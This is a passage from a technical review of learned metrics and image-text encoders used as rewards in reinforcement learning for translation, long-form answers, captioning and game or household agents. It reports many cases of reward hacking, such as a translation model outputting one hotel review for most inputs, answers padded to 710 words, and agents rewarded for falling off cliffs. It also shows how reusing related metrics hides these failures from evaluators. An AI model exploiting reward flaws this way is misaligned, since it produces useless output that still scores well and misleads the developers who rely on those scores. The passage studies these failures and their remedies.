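where *x* is a source sentence, *y* its reference and $\mathcal{Y}(x)$ a set of 12 candidate translations. The loss Δ is large when the metric gives a candidate a low score, so the model learns to make high-scoring candidates more probable.

With BLEURT as the reward, the English–German model began to translate all kinds of sentences as the same clumsy hotel review. The review praises the hotel's location and calls the staff "hilfehilfsbereit", a non-word meaning roughly "help-helpful". Two versions of it, differing only in one capital letter, made up 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations. BLEURT gave the review 0.87 when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was "a", and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you".

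Yan and colleagues call such texts universal translations. They found others for BARTScore, where a German–English model kept repeating "Mallorca!" When they used only the probability of the reference given the output, they found endings that could follow a correct translation without lowering its score.

The table shows what happened to five metrics for English to German when each one served as the reward. A fall of more than 100% means the score became negative.

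| Reward | BLEU | BERTScore | BARTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | −0.2% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| BARTScore | −100% | −177% | +92% | −80% | −574% |
| BLEURT | −100% | −107% | −20% | +15% | −435% |
| COMET | −15% | −3% | −1% | +2% | +13% |

A researcher who tracked only BLEURT would have seen a 15% improvement while the translations became useless. The failure was immediately clear from the other metrics. This did not happen for translation into English, where several of the other metrics rose along with BLEURT, so a reward that is safe for one language can fail for another.

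Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the data used to train the translation models, which explains why a model could easily produce one. They suggest that BLEURT accepted the reviews because similar patterns had entered its own training data. For BARTScore, they blame its use of a model's probabilities, which favours predictable text. The earlier study by He and colleagues also found that probability-based scores could overrate a string of common phrases.

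Training on BERTScore caused no collapse. The metric's formula probably helps, since every word of the reference needs a similar word in the output, and a hotel review has few good matches for a sentence about an election. However, training raised the score by only 0.7% before progress stopped, so the experiment didn't test the metric on text very different from ordinary translations.

The COMET result is harder to interpret because BLEU, which fell by 15%, also falls when a translation uses good synonyms. Comparing two metrics can reveal a collapse like BLEURT's, but human ratings are needed to tell whether a moderate disagreement reflects better wording or worse translations.

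### Metric interference

Developers often try to solve this problem by optimising one metric and reporting another. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, argue that this isn't enough if the two metrics are related. Metric interference is their term for using the same metric, or related ones, both to develop a system and to evaluate it. Many translation metrics have similar architectures and were trained on similar human ratings, so they may overrate the same outputs.

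Tower-v2-7B, a language model for translation, generated 20 candidate Chinese translations of each English sentence, and a metric selected among them. The "Greedy" row shows the results when the model took the most probable next token each time. CometKiwi scores a translation without a reference, and xCOMET is a larger relative of COMET.

| Method of choosing | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | xCOMET |
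|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 87.27 |
| chrF | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 86.76 |
| COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 87.95 |
| BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 87.61 |

Selecting translations by their COMET scores also raised their CometKiwi and xCOMET scores, but chrF fell by 3.5 points. A developer who reported only xCOMET would have concluded that the improvement held on an independent metric.

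For comparison, Pombal and colleagues looked at an improvement that involved no metric, replacing the 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one. COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of change for over 70% of sentences. With COMET selection, they agreed on about 63%, but for many of the rest, COMET rose while chrF fell. Even where chrF did not change, COMET was almost 2 points higher. In ordinary comparisons, a gap of that size would suggest that people prefer the higher-scoring system about 95% of the time.

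A comparison of COMET with human scores from the 2024 WMT contest showed a similar distortion. A version of Tower-v2 that used COMET to choose its outputs came first in all 11 language pairs on the automatic metrics, but not in the human ratings.

*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) tested whether people saw an improvement when a metric was used to select translations. The study sampled 128 translations per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro and used each of many metrics to choose one. Raters marked errors in the translations of 400 source segments for each of six language pairs, with one person rating all the translations of a segment. Translations chosen with a single neural metric were generally no better than those from greedy decoding. In four combinations of metric and language pair, they were significantly worse, even though other neural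 metrics rated them significantly better.

The results for Chinese user reviews translated into English show how a higher score can hide a drop in translation quality. The figures are average error penalties, so lower is better. MetricX is a learned metric from Google. The ensemble ranks the samples by several metrics, including neural and word-overlap ones, and keeps the one with the best average rank.

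| Method of choosing | Fluency | Accuracy | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.51 | 1.23 | 0.54 | 2.28 |
| MetricX | 0.22 | 2.36 | 0.35 | 2.93 |
| xCOMET | 0.23 | 2.24 | 0.36 | 2.83 |
| COMET-22 | 0.32 | 1.75 | 0.38 | 2.45 |
| Ensemble | 0.34 | 1.35 | 0.36 | 2.06 |

The translations selected by MetricX and xCOMET were more fluent but had nearly twice the penalty for inaccuracy. In one example, a seller says that an order hasn't gone out yet and will ship in the afternoon. Both metrics selected a translation in which the item is out of stock. MetricX rated this translation much better than the greedy one, which had no accuracy errors.

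Accuracy fell for most language pairs, but not for every kind of text. For English user reviews translated into German, MetricX reduced the accuracy penalty from 2.32 to 0.89, although the penalty for style and other problems rose. The figures for individual kinds of text come from small samples.

Earlier studies found that people preferred translations chosen by a neural metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came mainly from better fluency and style. Newer language models already write fluently, so a metric can improve their style only a little, and the inaccuracies it lets through outweigh that improvement. If they are right, a metric that is a useful reward for a weak policy can be harmful for a strong one.

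The ensemble beat greedy decoding by a statistically significant margin and came first in five of the six language pairs. Kovacs and colleagues explain that each metric overrates different bad translations, so few of these rank highly on every metric. In the seller example, CometKiwi and COMET-22 gave the inaccurate translation low scores. The human raters were independent of every metric, which makes this one of the best-supported improvements from optimising automatic scores. However, the evidence comes from one translation model and one rater per translation.

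Correcting the score afterwards has been less successful. Pombal and colleagues trained a model to predict, from other metrics, what COMET's scores would be without interference. On comparisons that involved the COMET-optimised Tower system, the corrected and original COMET scores both had a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.828 against human rankings. Among the strongest systems, the correction raised accuracy from 0.678 to 0.685. Some other choices of input metrics worked better, and the best reached 0.866 overall. Using xCOMET or MetricX alone gave no advantage over COMET.

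Interference was milder when a metric was used only to select training data. Pombal and colleagues used three metrics to pick 80,000 examples each from a pool of 10 million, then trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, on each selection. For English to Chinese, the model trained on CometKiwi's selection beat one trained on random examples on all nine metrics, including chrF (26.6 against 24.4) and BLEU (26.2 against 21.7). These two word-overlap metrics share no pretrained encoder with CometKiwi, so their higher scores are stronger evidence of improvement than a higher COMET score would be, though no human ratings confirm it. Filtering is probably safer because it only selects from existing translations. It can still select bad ones, but no policy can learn to write new ones that exploit the metric.

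### When a second reward outweighs BLEURT

BLEURT also appears in a more recent failure, but there the policy exploited the other reward, a readability score. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train small language models to translate into Chinese and Japanese. They added BLEURT to the readability score, which was meant to favour text that children and language learners could understand. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B translating into Chinese. The last column shows how often GPT-4o-mini, as judge, preferred a model's translations to those of the untrained model.

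| Training method | BLEURT | Outputs not in Chinese | Judge's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 14.7% | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.62 | 68.7% | 33.2% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.60 | 70.7% | 28.3% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.71 | 5.6% | 71.7% |
| GRPO with language penalty | 0.70 | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| MO-GRPO with language penalty | 0.71 | 0.6% | 74.0% |

Under ordinary GRPO, more than two-thirds of the outputs were not in Chinese. BLEURT penalised this, but the readability score rose by more than the BLEURT score fell. Two examples from the Japanese experiment show how this could happen. An English sentence that roughly restated the source got 0.99 for readability and 0.57 from BLEURT, a total of 1.56. A Japanese translation got 0.40 and 0.69, a total of 1.09. The developers would have had to give BLEURT about five times the weight of readability to reverse this order.

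BLEURT contributed to the failure by scoring an answer in the wrong language only 0.12 below a proper translation, which was too small a penalty. For Chinese, the share of outputs in the wrong language rose by 54 percentage points while BLEURT fell by 0.07, which suggests a similar gap of about 0.13 per affected output. The encoder-based reward for Tibetan described earlier had a separate rule for the script because its designers foresaw this weakness.

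Ichihara and colleagues explain mathematically why one reward can dominate. For uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between a single reward and GRPO's advantage equals the standard deviation of that reward divided by the standard deviation of the total. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy learns almost entirely from the second. MO-GRPO standardises each of the *K* rewards separately before adding them up:

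$$A = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_i)}{\text{std}(R_i)}.$$

Both correlations are then 0.71. Wang and colleagues used the same remedy for their video role-playing rewards.

Standardising gives the rewards equal influence but doesn't make either more accurate. In a group containing only the English and the Japanese output above, the English one would get +1 for readability and −1 for BLEURT, and the Japanese one would get the reverse. Both totals would be zero, so training would favour neither. Standardising could also amplify a reward whose small differences are mostly noise. The researchers acknowledge that equal weights may be wrong when some rewards are more reliable than others.

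A simple rule worked nearly as well as standardising the rewards. When the researchers gave a very bad readability score to any output not in Chinese, ordinary GRPO produced the wrong language in only 1.2% of cases, and the judge preferred its translations to those of the untrained model 71.5% of the time. However, the researchers had to know about the flaw to write the rule, while standardising the rewards reduced the problem without that knowledge.

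The judge, GPT-4o-mini, supplied neither reward, so the evaluation was independent of the optimisation, but nobody checked its verdicts against human ratings. Some of those verdicts are hard to explain. For Qwen, another model translating into Japanese, MO-GRPO left BLEURT at 0.67 and raised readability only from 0.66 to 0.67, yet the judge preferred the MO-GRPO outputs 88.8% of the time. The outputs may have improved in ways that neither reward measures, or the judge may have responded to some irrelevant change in style. The large shift into the wrong language is more certain, because it was measured with a language detector.

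### Long answers to open questions

Translations of one sentence resemble each other, but good answers to an open question can have very little in common. This should make similarity to a reference a worse reward, and Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, tested it against alternatives. They used GRPO to train two Qwen2.5 models on three collections of questions and instructions. Each run used one of four rewards:

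- ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference;
- BERTScore;
- GRM, a reward model with three billion parameters that reads only the question and the answer;
- PrefBERT, their own learned metric, with 150 million parameters.

Like BLEURT, PrefBERT is a cross-encoder that compares an answer with its reference. It was trained on about 19,000 answers rated on a five-point scale.

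GPT-4 then graded the trained models' answers from 1 to 5. Four of the researchers also rated the three-billion-parameter models' answers to 150 prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. The table includes models trained to imitate the references directly, without a reward.

| Training | GPT-4 grade, 1.5B model | GPT-4 grade, 3B model | Human grade, 3B model | Average words, 3B model |
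|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| GRM | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| Imitation of references | 2.57 | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

BERTScore rose by about 0.25 during training, but GPT-4 judged that the training made both models worse. The smaller model declined more, with the share of its answers graded 4 or 5 falling from 39% to 6.5%. The human raters put the larger model about level with the untrained one, so the evidence that training harmed the larger model is weak. Neither GPT-4 nor the human raters found a clear benefit.

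The poor results may be due partly to the references, not just the encoder. One of the three collections consists of answers from a Reddit forum, which are often casual and sometimes wrong, and models that imitated the references directly did very badly. Rewarding similarity to a poor reference trains the policy towards poor answers, even if the reward measures similarity perfectly. Consistent with this explanation, the smaller model got almost the same GPT-4 grade from BERTScore training as from direct imitation.

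But PrefBERT used the same references, policies and training algorithm, and GPT-4 gave the models trained with it much higher grades. PrefBERT had learned from ratings to judge how good an answer was relative to its reference, not just how similar the two were. This suggests that an encoder can provide a useful reward for long answers if it is trained to predict something close to the quality developers want.

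GRM shows why the choice of judge matters. By step 60 of training, the larger model wrote answers up to the maximum length, and its finished version averaged 710 words. Li and colleagues describe this increase in length as reward hacking. GPT-4 gave the model the highest grade of all the trained models, but the human raters preferred the untrained model. The reward and GPT-4 apparently both favoured longer answers, so GPT-4's grades did not reveal the problem, even though GPT-4 was not used in training.

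PrefBERT's advantage in the human ratings is modest and not entirely clear. Its overall grade of 3.36 is lower than its grade for each of the three collections, which range from 3.5 to 3.6, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The raters couldn't see the model names, but they knew the purpose of the study. The models trained with PrefBERT used structured formatting in 81% of answers, compared with 29% for the untrained model. The raters often praised the readability of such answers, so part of the improvement may be in presentation.

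GRM's failure is easier to detect than BERTScore's. Growth in answer length from 194 to 710 words is an obvious warning, and a developer can monitor length without a judge. With BERTScore, a model that has drifted towards its references writes short, generic answers, which a reader could mistake for a lack of ability.

### Rewarding what a reader can recover

Another way to reward a text is to test whether somebody could answer questions from it. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of reward in AVPO, a system that generates a reconstruction of a text from one of the activations, or internal vectors, that a language model produces while reading it. The reconstruction is meant to show people what information the vector contains. A typical failure is a fluent reconstruction with an invented date or name.

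AVPO first learns to reproduce the source text word for word. For each vector it then writes eight reconstructions, and a reward determines which ones serve as good and bad examples. Training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred text in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. For a source *x* and a reconstruction $\hat x$, the reward is

$$R(x,\hat x) = \lambda_g G(x,\hat x) + \lambda_d D(x,\hat x) + \lambda_a A(x,\hat x),$$

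with weights that add up to 1. To calculate *G* and *D*, one language model answers a question about the gist and another about a detail, using only the reconstruction, and a judge compares the answers with the source. *A* is the F1 score for the proper nouns and numbers that the two texts share. A fluent paraphrase with the wrong year can still score well on gist, but it loses reward on the other parts if the question or the list of numbers covers the year.

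The table shows three combinations of a model that supplies the vectors and a model that turns them into text. "Repetitive" is the share of reconstructions in which at least half of the four-word sequences are repeated.

| Source of vectors and decoder | Training stage | Gist | Detail | Repetitive | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, decoded by itself | Before DPO | 0.415 | 0.500 | 0.6% | 27 |
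| | One round | 0.480 | 0.541 | 16.3% | 43 |
| | Four rounds | 0.593 | 0.624 | 28.4% | 49 |
| Mistral 24B, decoded by itself | Before DPO | 0.438 | 0.508 | 0.3% | 26 |
| | One round | 0.497 | 0.550 | 30.1% | 39 |
| | Four rounds | 0.572 | 0.602 | 55.5% | 47 |
| Mistral 24B, decoded by Qwen3-4B | Before DPO | 0.363 | 0.460 | 0.5% | 28 |
| | One round | 0.472 | 0.534 | 2.0% | 30 |
| | Five rounds | 0.637 | 0.640 | 30.3% | 49 |

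The scores for gist and detail rose in every case. However, the setup involves the most direct form of metric interference, because the same model, Qwen3-32B, answered and judged the questions in both training and the main test. The test used new texts, so AVPO could not have memorised the answers, but any weakness in Qwen3-32B's judgement would have inflated both the rewards and the results.

The growing repetition suggests that the reward missed a flaw that readers would notice. None of its three parts directly penalises repetition. A reader would find a reconstruction worse if half of it were repetition, but a model could still find the answer to a question in it. Longer outputs may also give the policy more chances to mention the right detail.

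Repetition doesn't seem to explain the whole improvement. When Qwen3-4B decoded Mistral's vectors, the first round of DPO raised gist by 0.109 and detail by 0.074, while repetition rose only from 0.5% to 2% and the average length grew by two words. Later rounds raised the scores further but also produced much more repetition. Stopping after one round would have given up part of the measured improvement but kept the outputs readable. Zhao and colleagues also found that imitating the preferred reconstructions without comparing them with rejected ones helped only marginally, so the comparison was important.

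More independent evidence comes from tests on harmful requests and clinical summaries, two kinds of text outside the main training data. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, had supplied none of the rewards. AVPO recovered the general intent of the texts better and invented patient names far less often than systems trained to answer questions directly from the vectors. But those systems also differ from AVPO in how they work, so the comparison can't show how much of the advantage came from the reward.

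## Training agents and image captioners on encoder rewards

Developers also use image-text encoders such as CLIP to reward image captioners and agents that act on camera images. Captioning is the simpler case, because anyone can read a caption and see how the reward has changed it.

### Captions that lose their grammar

Captioners usually learn to imitate reference captions, which tend to mention only the most prominent objects. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (Cho and colleagues, 2022) used CLIPScore as the reward to get captions that would distinguish an image from similar ones. The captioner was trained on reference captions for 15 passes through the data, then with the reward for another 25. For each image in the second stage, the model wrote one caption with beam search and another by taking the most probable word at each step. Training raised the probability of the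 beam-search caption if it scored higher than the other caption, and lowered it if it scored lower.

The captions became more detailed but also repetitive and ungrammatical. One caption for a photograph of an airport ended with "terminal window motion position area motionn". CLIP's pretraining does little to make it sensitive to grammar, as the tests of word order suggested, so adding loosely relevant words can raise the score.

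The table compares this reward with CIDEr, a common word-overlap score for captions. The last column shows how often a search with the caption ranked the right image first.

| Reward | CLIPScore | CIDEr | BERTScore | Right image first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 0.759 | 124.9 | 0.942 | 20.9% |
| CLIPScore | 0.860 | 11.2 | 0.882 | 42.5% |
| CLIPScore with grammar term | 0.793 | 71.0 | 0.924 | 35.8% |

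Searching with human reference captions ranked the right image first only 29.5% of the time. But the search also used CLIP, so this result is another case of metric interference and weak evidence that the new captions would help a person find the image.

To restore the grammar, Cho and colleagues damaged reference captions by repeating, removing, inserting or shuffling words. They then trained a small network on top of CLIP's text encoder to tell the damaged captions from the originals. Its output *g(c)* is the estimated probability that caption *c* is grammatical, and the new reward is

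$$R = 2 \times \text{CLIPScore} + g(c).$$

Based on the table, dropping the nonsense lowers CLIPScore by about 0.067, which lowers the reward by about 0.13. The total reward therefore rises if dropping the nonsense raises *g* by more than 0.13. The researchers also fine-tuned the text encoder on the damaged captions, so the extra term may not account for all of the improvement.

Annotators comparing captions for 50 images preferred the captioner with the grammar term in 51.0% of comparisons and the one trained on CIDEr in 30.8%, with ties in the rest. The first captioner's advantage over one trained only on references was smaller (49.0% against 41.8%), and it nearly disappeared when annotators judged only how well a caption described the relations between objects (44.6% against 44.2%). CLIP often fails to detect such relations, so a captioner could hardly learn them from a CLIP-based reward.

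### Teaching a simulated robot to kneel

In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid robot with the simplest encoder reward for agents. The reward was CLIP's similarity between the current camera image and a written goal. Each goal was a single sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and nobody had to write a formula defining kneeling by joints and angles.

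| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Kneeling, lotus position, standing up, arms raised, doing the splits | 100% each |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Standing on one leg | 0% |
| Arms crossed | 0% |

The researchers trained the robot four times per task and evaluated the version with the highest CLIP reward. One of them watched 100 episodes for each task and counted an episode as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of it. For five tasks, the chosen robot did what the sentence described, even though choosing by the reward could have favoured one that exploited it.

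The robot may have been physically unable to stand on one leg because its feet are round. Standing with crossed arms or hands on hips looks much like ordinary standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP couldn't detect such a small difference in posture. In those two tasks, success depends on a small part of the image, just as a wrong number is a small part of a long translation.

Encoder size had a dramatic effect. With each of three smaller versions of CLIP, the robot never learned to kneel, while with the largest public version it succeeded in 100% of episodes. The researchers also measured how well each version's reward agreed with human labels of whether an image showed the goal. If ρ is the correlation between the two, their measure of disagreement is

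$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

This distance shrank smoothly as the encoders grew, with no sign of the size at which training would start to work. The jump from 0% to 100% is based on only two training runs per encoder, so the exact size at which it occurs is uncertain.

Training also worked better when the images looked realistic. With the simulator's original graphics, the trained robot knelt in 36% of episodes. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle then raised it to 100%. In a simpler task, driving a car to the top of a hill, agents learned nothing until the researchers gave the hill and the car realistic textures.

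They also tested a correction that uses a second sentence to describe the neutral state, such as "a humanoid robot". Let **s**, **g** and **b** be the embeddings of the image, the goal and the neutral sentence, all scaled to length 1, and let *L* be the line through **b** and **g**. The corrected reward is

$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \alpha\,\text{proj}_L\,\mathbf{s} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g}\right\rVert^2.$$

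With α = 0, this is the ordinary cosine similarity. With a larger α, the reward depends less on features off the line from the neutral state to the goal, such as the background. The correction improved agreement with human labels, especially for the smaller encoders, but it wasn't necessary for the successes in the table.

A similarity score suits these tasks unusually well because the goal is a single pose, the whole body is in view, and each image can be judged a success or failure without reference to earlier ones. Rocamonde and colleagues call the rewards remarkably robust when the encoder is large enough, but they leave tests of robustness to optimisation for future work.

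### Rewards for falling off a cliff

Many tasks have an order. An agent may have to fetch a key before it goes to a door, and a picture of the agent beside the door doesn't show whether it has the key. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested encoder rewards on three games of this kind:

- Crafter, the two-dimensional version of Minecraft that Du and colleagues used for ELLM;
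- Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game with ladders, keys and locked doors;
- a Minigrid task in which the agent must visit several objects in the right sequence.

Each game had a written walkthrough, which had 97 instructions for Montezuma's Revenge. The agent received a similarity reward for the current instruction until the total reached a fixed amount, and the system then moved on to the next. Of the two rewards tested, Pixl2R compares the instruction with only the latest image, while ELLM- compares it with what changed over a stretch of behaviour. ELLM- is a variant of ELLM that uses the walkthrough instead of goals suggested by a language model and has no captioner with access to the game's internal state.

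First they edited matching pairs of behaviour and instruction so that the behaviour no longer satisfied the instruction. They put "do not" in front of the instruction or played the recording backwards. They also joined two tasks, then swapped the order of the steps or cut one off. The encoder's similarity scores stayed high in all these cases. The encoder was a version of CLIP they had fine-tuned on recordings of expert play, and they had included similar edited pairs in the training as examples of mismatches, so the failure wasn't due to a complete lack of relevant training.

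The same errors appeared during training. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards over large parts of the map, including for falling off cliffs. Agents also tended to collect reward for the easiest part of an instruction, such as moving in the right direction, without doing the rest.

The baseline was DEIR, which ignores the instructions and rewards the agent for observations that are new to it. Averaged over the three games, agents with Pixl2R scored 49% below this baseline, and agents with ELLM- scored 41% below. Agents with no added reward, which received only the game's own rare rewards, scored 28% below. They beat the agents with either encoder reward in every game, although the differences in Montezuma's Revenge were tiny.

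Tests on recorded behaviour would not have predicted this. On held-out pairs from Crafter, about 98% of the matches the fine-tuned encoders accepted were correct. But those pairs came from expert play, and an agent in training does many things an expert would not.

There are other possible causes besides false positives. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed walkthrough hindered the agent in Crafter because it didn't cover what to do when a zombie attacks. In Minigrid, whose abstract shapes look nothing like CLIP's training images, the encoder also missed many real successes.

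### Why a false reward may cost more than a missed one

Huang and colleagues argue that false positive rewards do more harm than missed ones. They treat the encoder's reward as an estimate, *h(s)*, of *V\*(s)*, the reward the agent could still earn from state *s* if it played perfectly. A false positive makes the estimate too high, and a missed reward makes it too low.

They then use a result that Cheng and colleagues proved in 2021, which divides an agent's shortfall from perfect play into the part due to imperfect learning and the part due to misleading estimates. Apart from a constant factor, the second part is at most

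$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[\sum_{t\ge1}(\beta\gamma)^{t-1}\big(V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\big)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}\big(h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\big)\right].$$

Here γ discounts later rewards, the agent relies less on the estimates as β increases, and $\tilde V^*$ is the highest value the agent can reach once the estimates are part of its reward. The sum on the left covers the states that a perfect player would visit. It grows when *h* is too low, which at worst leaves the agent with no guidance. The sum on the right covers the states that the agent visits, and it grows when *h* is too high. The agent visits overrated states more often, which can increase the error further.

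The intuition is plausible, but the proof does not fully support the claim. It assumes that definite states in the game mark the completion of each instruction, and Huang and colleagues accept that some readers will find this assumption too strong. It also compares upper bounds on the harm rather than the harm itself.

The treatment of missed rewards has another gap. To keep the right-hand sum from adding to the limit, *h(s)* must never exceed the value found by looking one step ahead and using *h* for the next state. Suppose the encoder estimates one state correctly but misses the next one on the path. Looking ahead from the first state then gives zero, which is less than the estimate for that state, so a missed reward can break the condition too.

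The experiments are better evidence. The researchers replaced the encoder with an "oracle", a program with access to the true state of the game, and added errors on purpose. One version removed *x*% of the correct rewards. Another kept them all but added a single reward of 0.1 at places covering *x*% of the map. The false rewards did more damage. The two percentages aren't equivalent, though. A map has far more places than a walkthrough has goals, so the test compares many small false rewards with a few missing ones.

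A separate experiment in Montezuma's Revenge shows how much damage particular kinds of false reward can do. It used RND, another method that favours unfamiliar observations, as the novelty reward. The middle column shows total reward over all of training, so faster learning gives a higher figure.

| Rewards | Reward over training | Reached the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Game's own reward only | failed | 0% |
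| Perfect instruction reward | 0.287 | 100% |
| Novelty | 0.550 | 100% |
| Novelty and perfect instruction reward | 0.608 | 100% |
| Novelty and rewards for coming near each target | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Novelty and rewards for instructions in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

An agent with only the novelty reward, which is like an agent missing all its instruction rewards, did far better than the agents with false rewards. When the agent could earn instruction rewards in any order, it kept returning to the door for the last instruction's reward, though it had no key and couldn't leave. It would have earned more by completing every step, but it rarely discovered this.

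The table also weakens the headline comparison with novelty-seeking. The agent was slower with even a perfect instruction reward than with novelty alone, because the walkthrough led it down a ladder and along a conveyor belt when it could have jumped straight to a rope. So some of the 49% and 41% shortfalls could come from following instructions rather than from errors in the encoder.

### Paying once, and less for frequent matches

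The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose, BiMI (binary mutual information), gives up most of the encoder's detail. For instruction $l_k$ and recent behaviour τ, the reward is

$$r = \max\!\left(\mathbf{1}\big[p(l_k\mid\tau)\ge\hat q\,\big] - p(l_k),\; 0\right).$$

The bracket equals 1 if the similarity $p(l_k\mid\tau)$ reaches a threshold $\hat q$, and 0 otherwise. The agent gets this reward once, and the system then moves to the next instruction. To set the threshold, the researchers take examples of behaviour that satisfies its instruction and choose a value that about 90% of them reach. From the 1 that a match earns, they subtract $p(l_k)$, the share of time steps in the previous round of training in which the instruction's similarity reached the threshold.

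Suppose "climb down the ladder" passes the threshold in 2% of time steps. A match then earns a reward of 0.98. If encoder errors make the instruction pass in 60% of steps, a match earns only 0.40.

The calibration uses only correct examples, so it limits missed rewards to about one in ten but puts no bound on false ones. A false match also moves the agent on to the next instruction before it has completed the current one. The subtraction helps with instructions that match nearly everything, but it treats an instruction that often matches falsely the same as one that the agent often carries out.

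The table shows the scores. The scales differ between games, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty (DEIR) | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R with threshold only | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R and novelty | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
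| Pixl2R with BiMI, and novelty | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| ELLM- with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- with BiMI, and novelty | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

BiMI raised Pixl2R's score by 199% in Minigrid but lowered it by 15% in Crafter. The threshold alone had improved the Crafter score, so the subtraction caused the drop. Players in Crafter have to drink water repeatedly to survive, and BiMI reduced the reward for drinking because it was so frequent.

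In Montezuma's Revenge, BiMI worked much better when combined with the novelty reward. The combination scored over 50% more than novelty alone, while adding the uncorrected Pixl2R reward to novelty made almost no difference. Huang and colleagues suggest that the rare instruction rewards mark the important places and the novelty reward keeps the agent exploring between them.

In Minigrid, however, the combination was barely ahead of novelty alone, by less than the variation between runs. In Crafter it still performed well below an agent with no added reward. BiMI clearly reduces some of the harm from a noisy encoder, but the resulting reward improved on novelty-seeking alone in only one of the three games.

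### Credit for new progress

*Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the actions of language-model agents that work through text with those of a successful attempt, instead of with a written instruction. Its method, SCPO, builds on GiGPO, a relative of GRPO that also compares actions taken in the same state.

The problem they address is that a single success or failure at the end determines the credit for every step. If an agent finds the right pan, washes it and then puts it in the wrong cupboard, training discourages the washing as well. SCPO recovers some credit for such steps:

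1. The agent attempts the same task several times, and a check by the environment sorts the attempts into successes and failures.
2. The longest successful attempt becomes the reference.
3. A frozen cross-encoder scores the similarity of every step in a failed attempt to every step of the reference.
4. A failed step earns credit only if it matches a reference step closely enough and that step lies beyond all those already credited.

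For a step with similarity *M* to its match, the credit is

$$\frac{\max(0,\,M-\lambda)}{1-\lambda}.$$

For example, when λ is 0.5, a similarity of 0.9 gives a reward of 0.8. Walking back and forth between the same two rooms may produce many close matches, but the agent can be rewarded only once for each reference step.

The table gives success rates for ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and WebShop, in which the agent must buy a product that fits a description.

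| Model and method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model, GiGPO | 86.7% | 65.0% |
| 1.5B model, SCPO | 93.7% | 74.8% |
| 7B model, GiGPO | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| 7B model, SCPO | 95.3% | 77.5% |

Xu and colleagues took the GiGPO figures from the original GiGPO paper and matched its settings, so a difference in software could explain a little of the gap. When they allowed repeated credit, the smaller model's success rate on ALFWorld fell by 3.6 points, to 90.1%. The drop fits their explanation, but SCPO's results had a standard deviation of 4.1 points over three runs, so the benefit of forbidding repeated credit is uncertain.

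SCPO limits false positives mainly by giving the encoder a minor role. The environment still determines which attempts succeeded, and the extra credit never changes a failure into a success. However, SCPO does nothing when every attempt fails, which is when an agent most needs guidance. A matched step can also be wrong in context, since the cross-encoder measures only how similar two descriptions are.

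The method brought no clear improvement in preliminary experiments on mathematics and programming. Xu and colleagues think the cross-encoder couldn't reliably distinguish a correct step in a derivation from a subtly incorrect one. Progress is easier to recognise in household tasks, because it usually involves a visible change of place or object.

### Stronger graders and the wrong drawer

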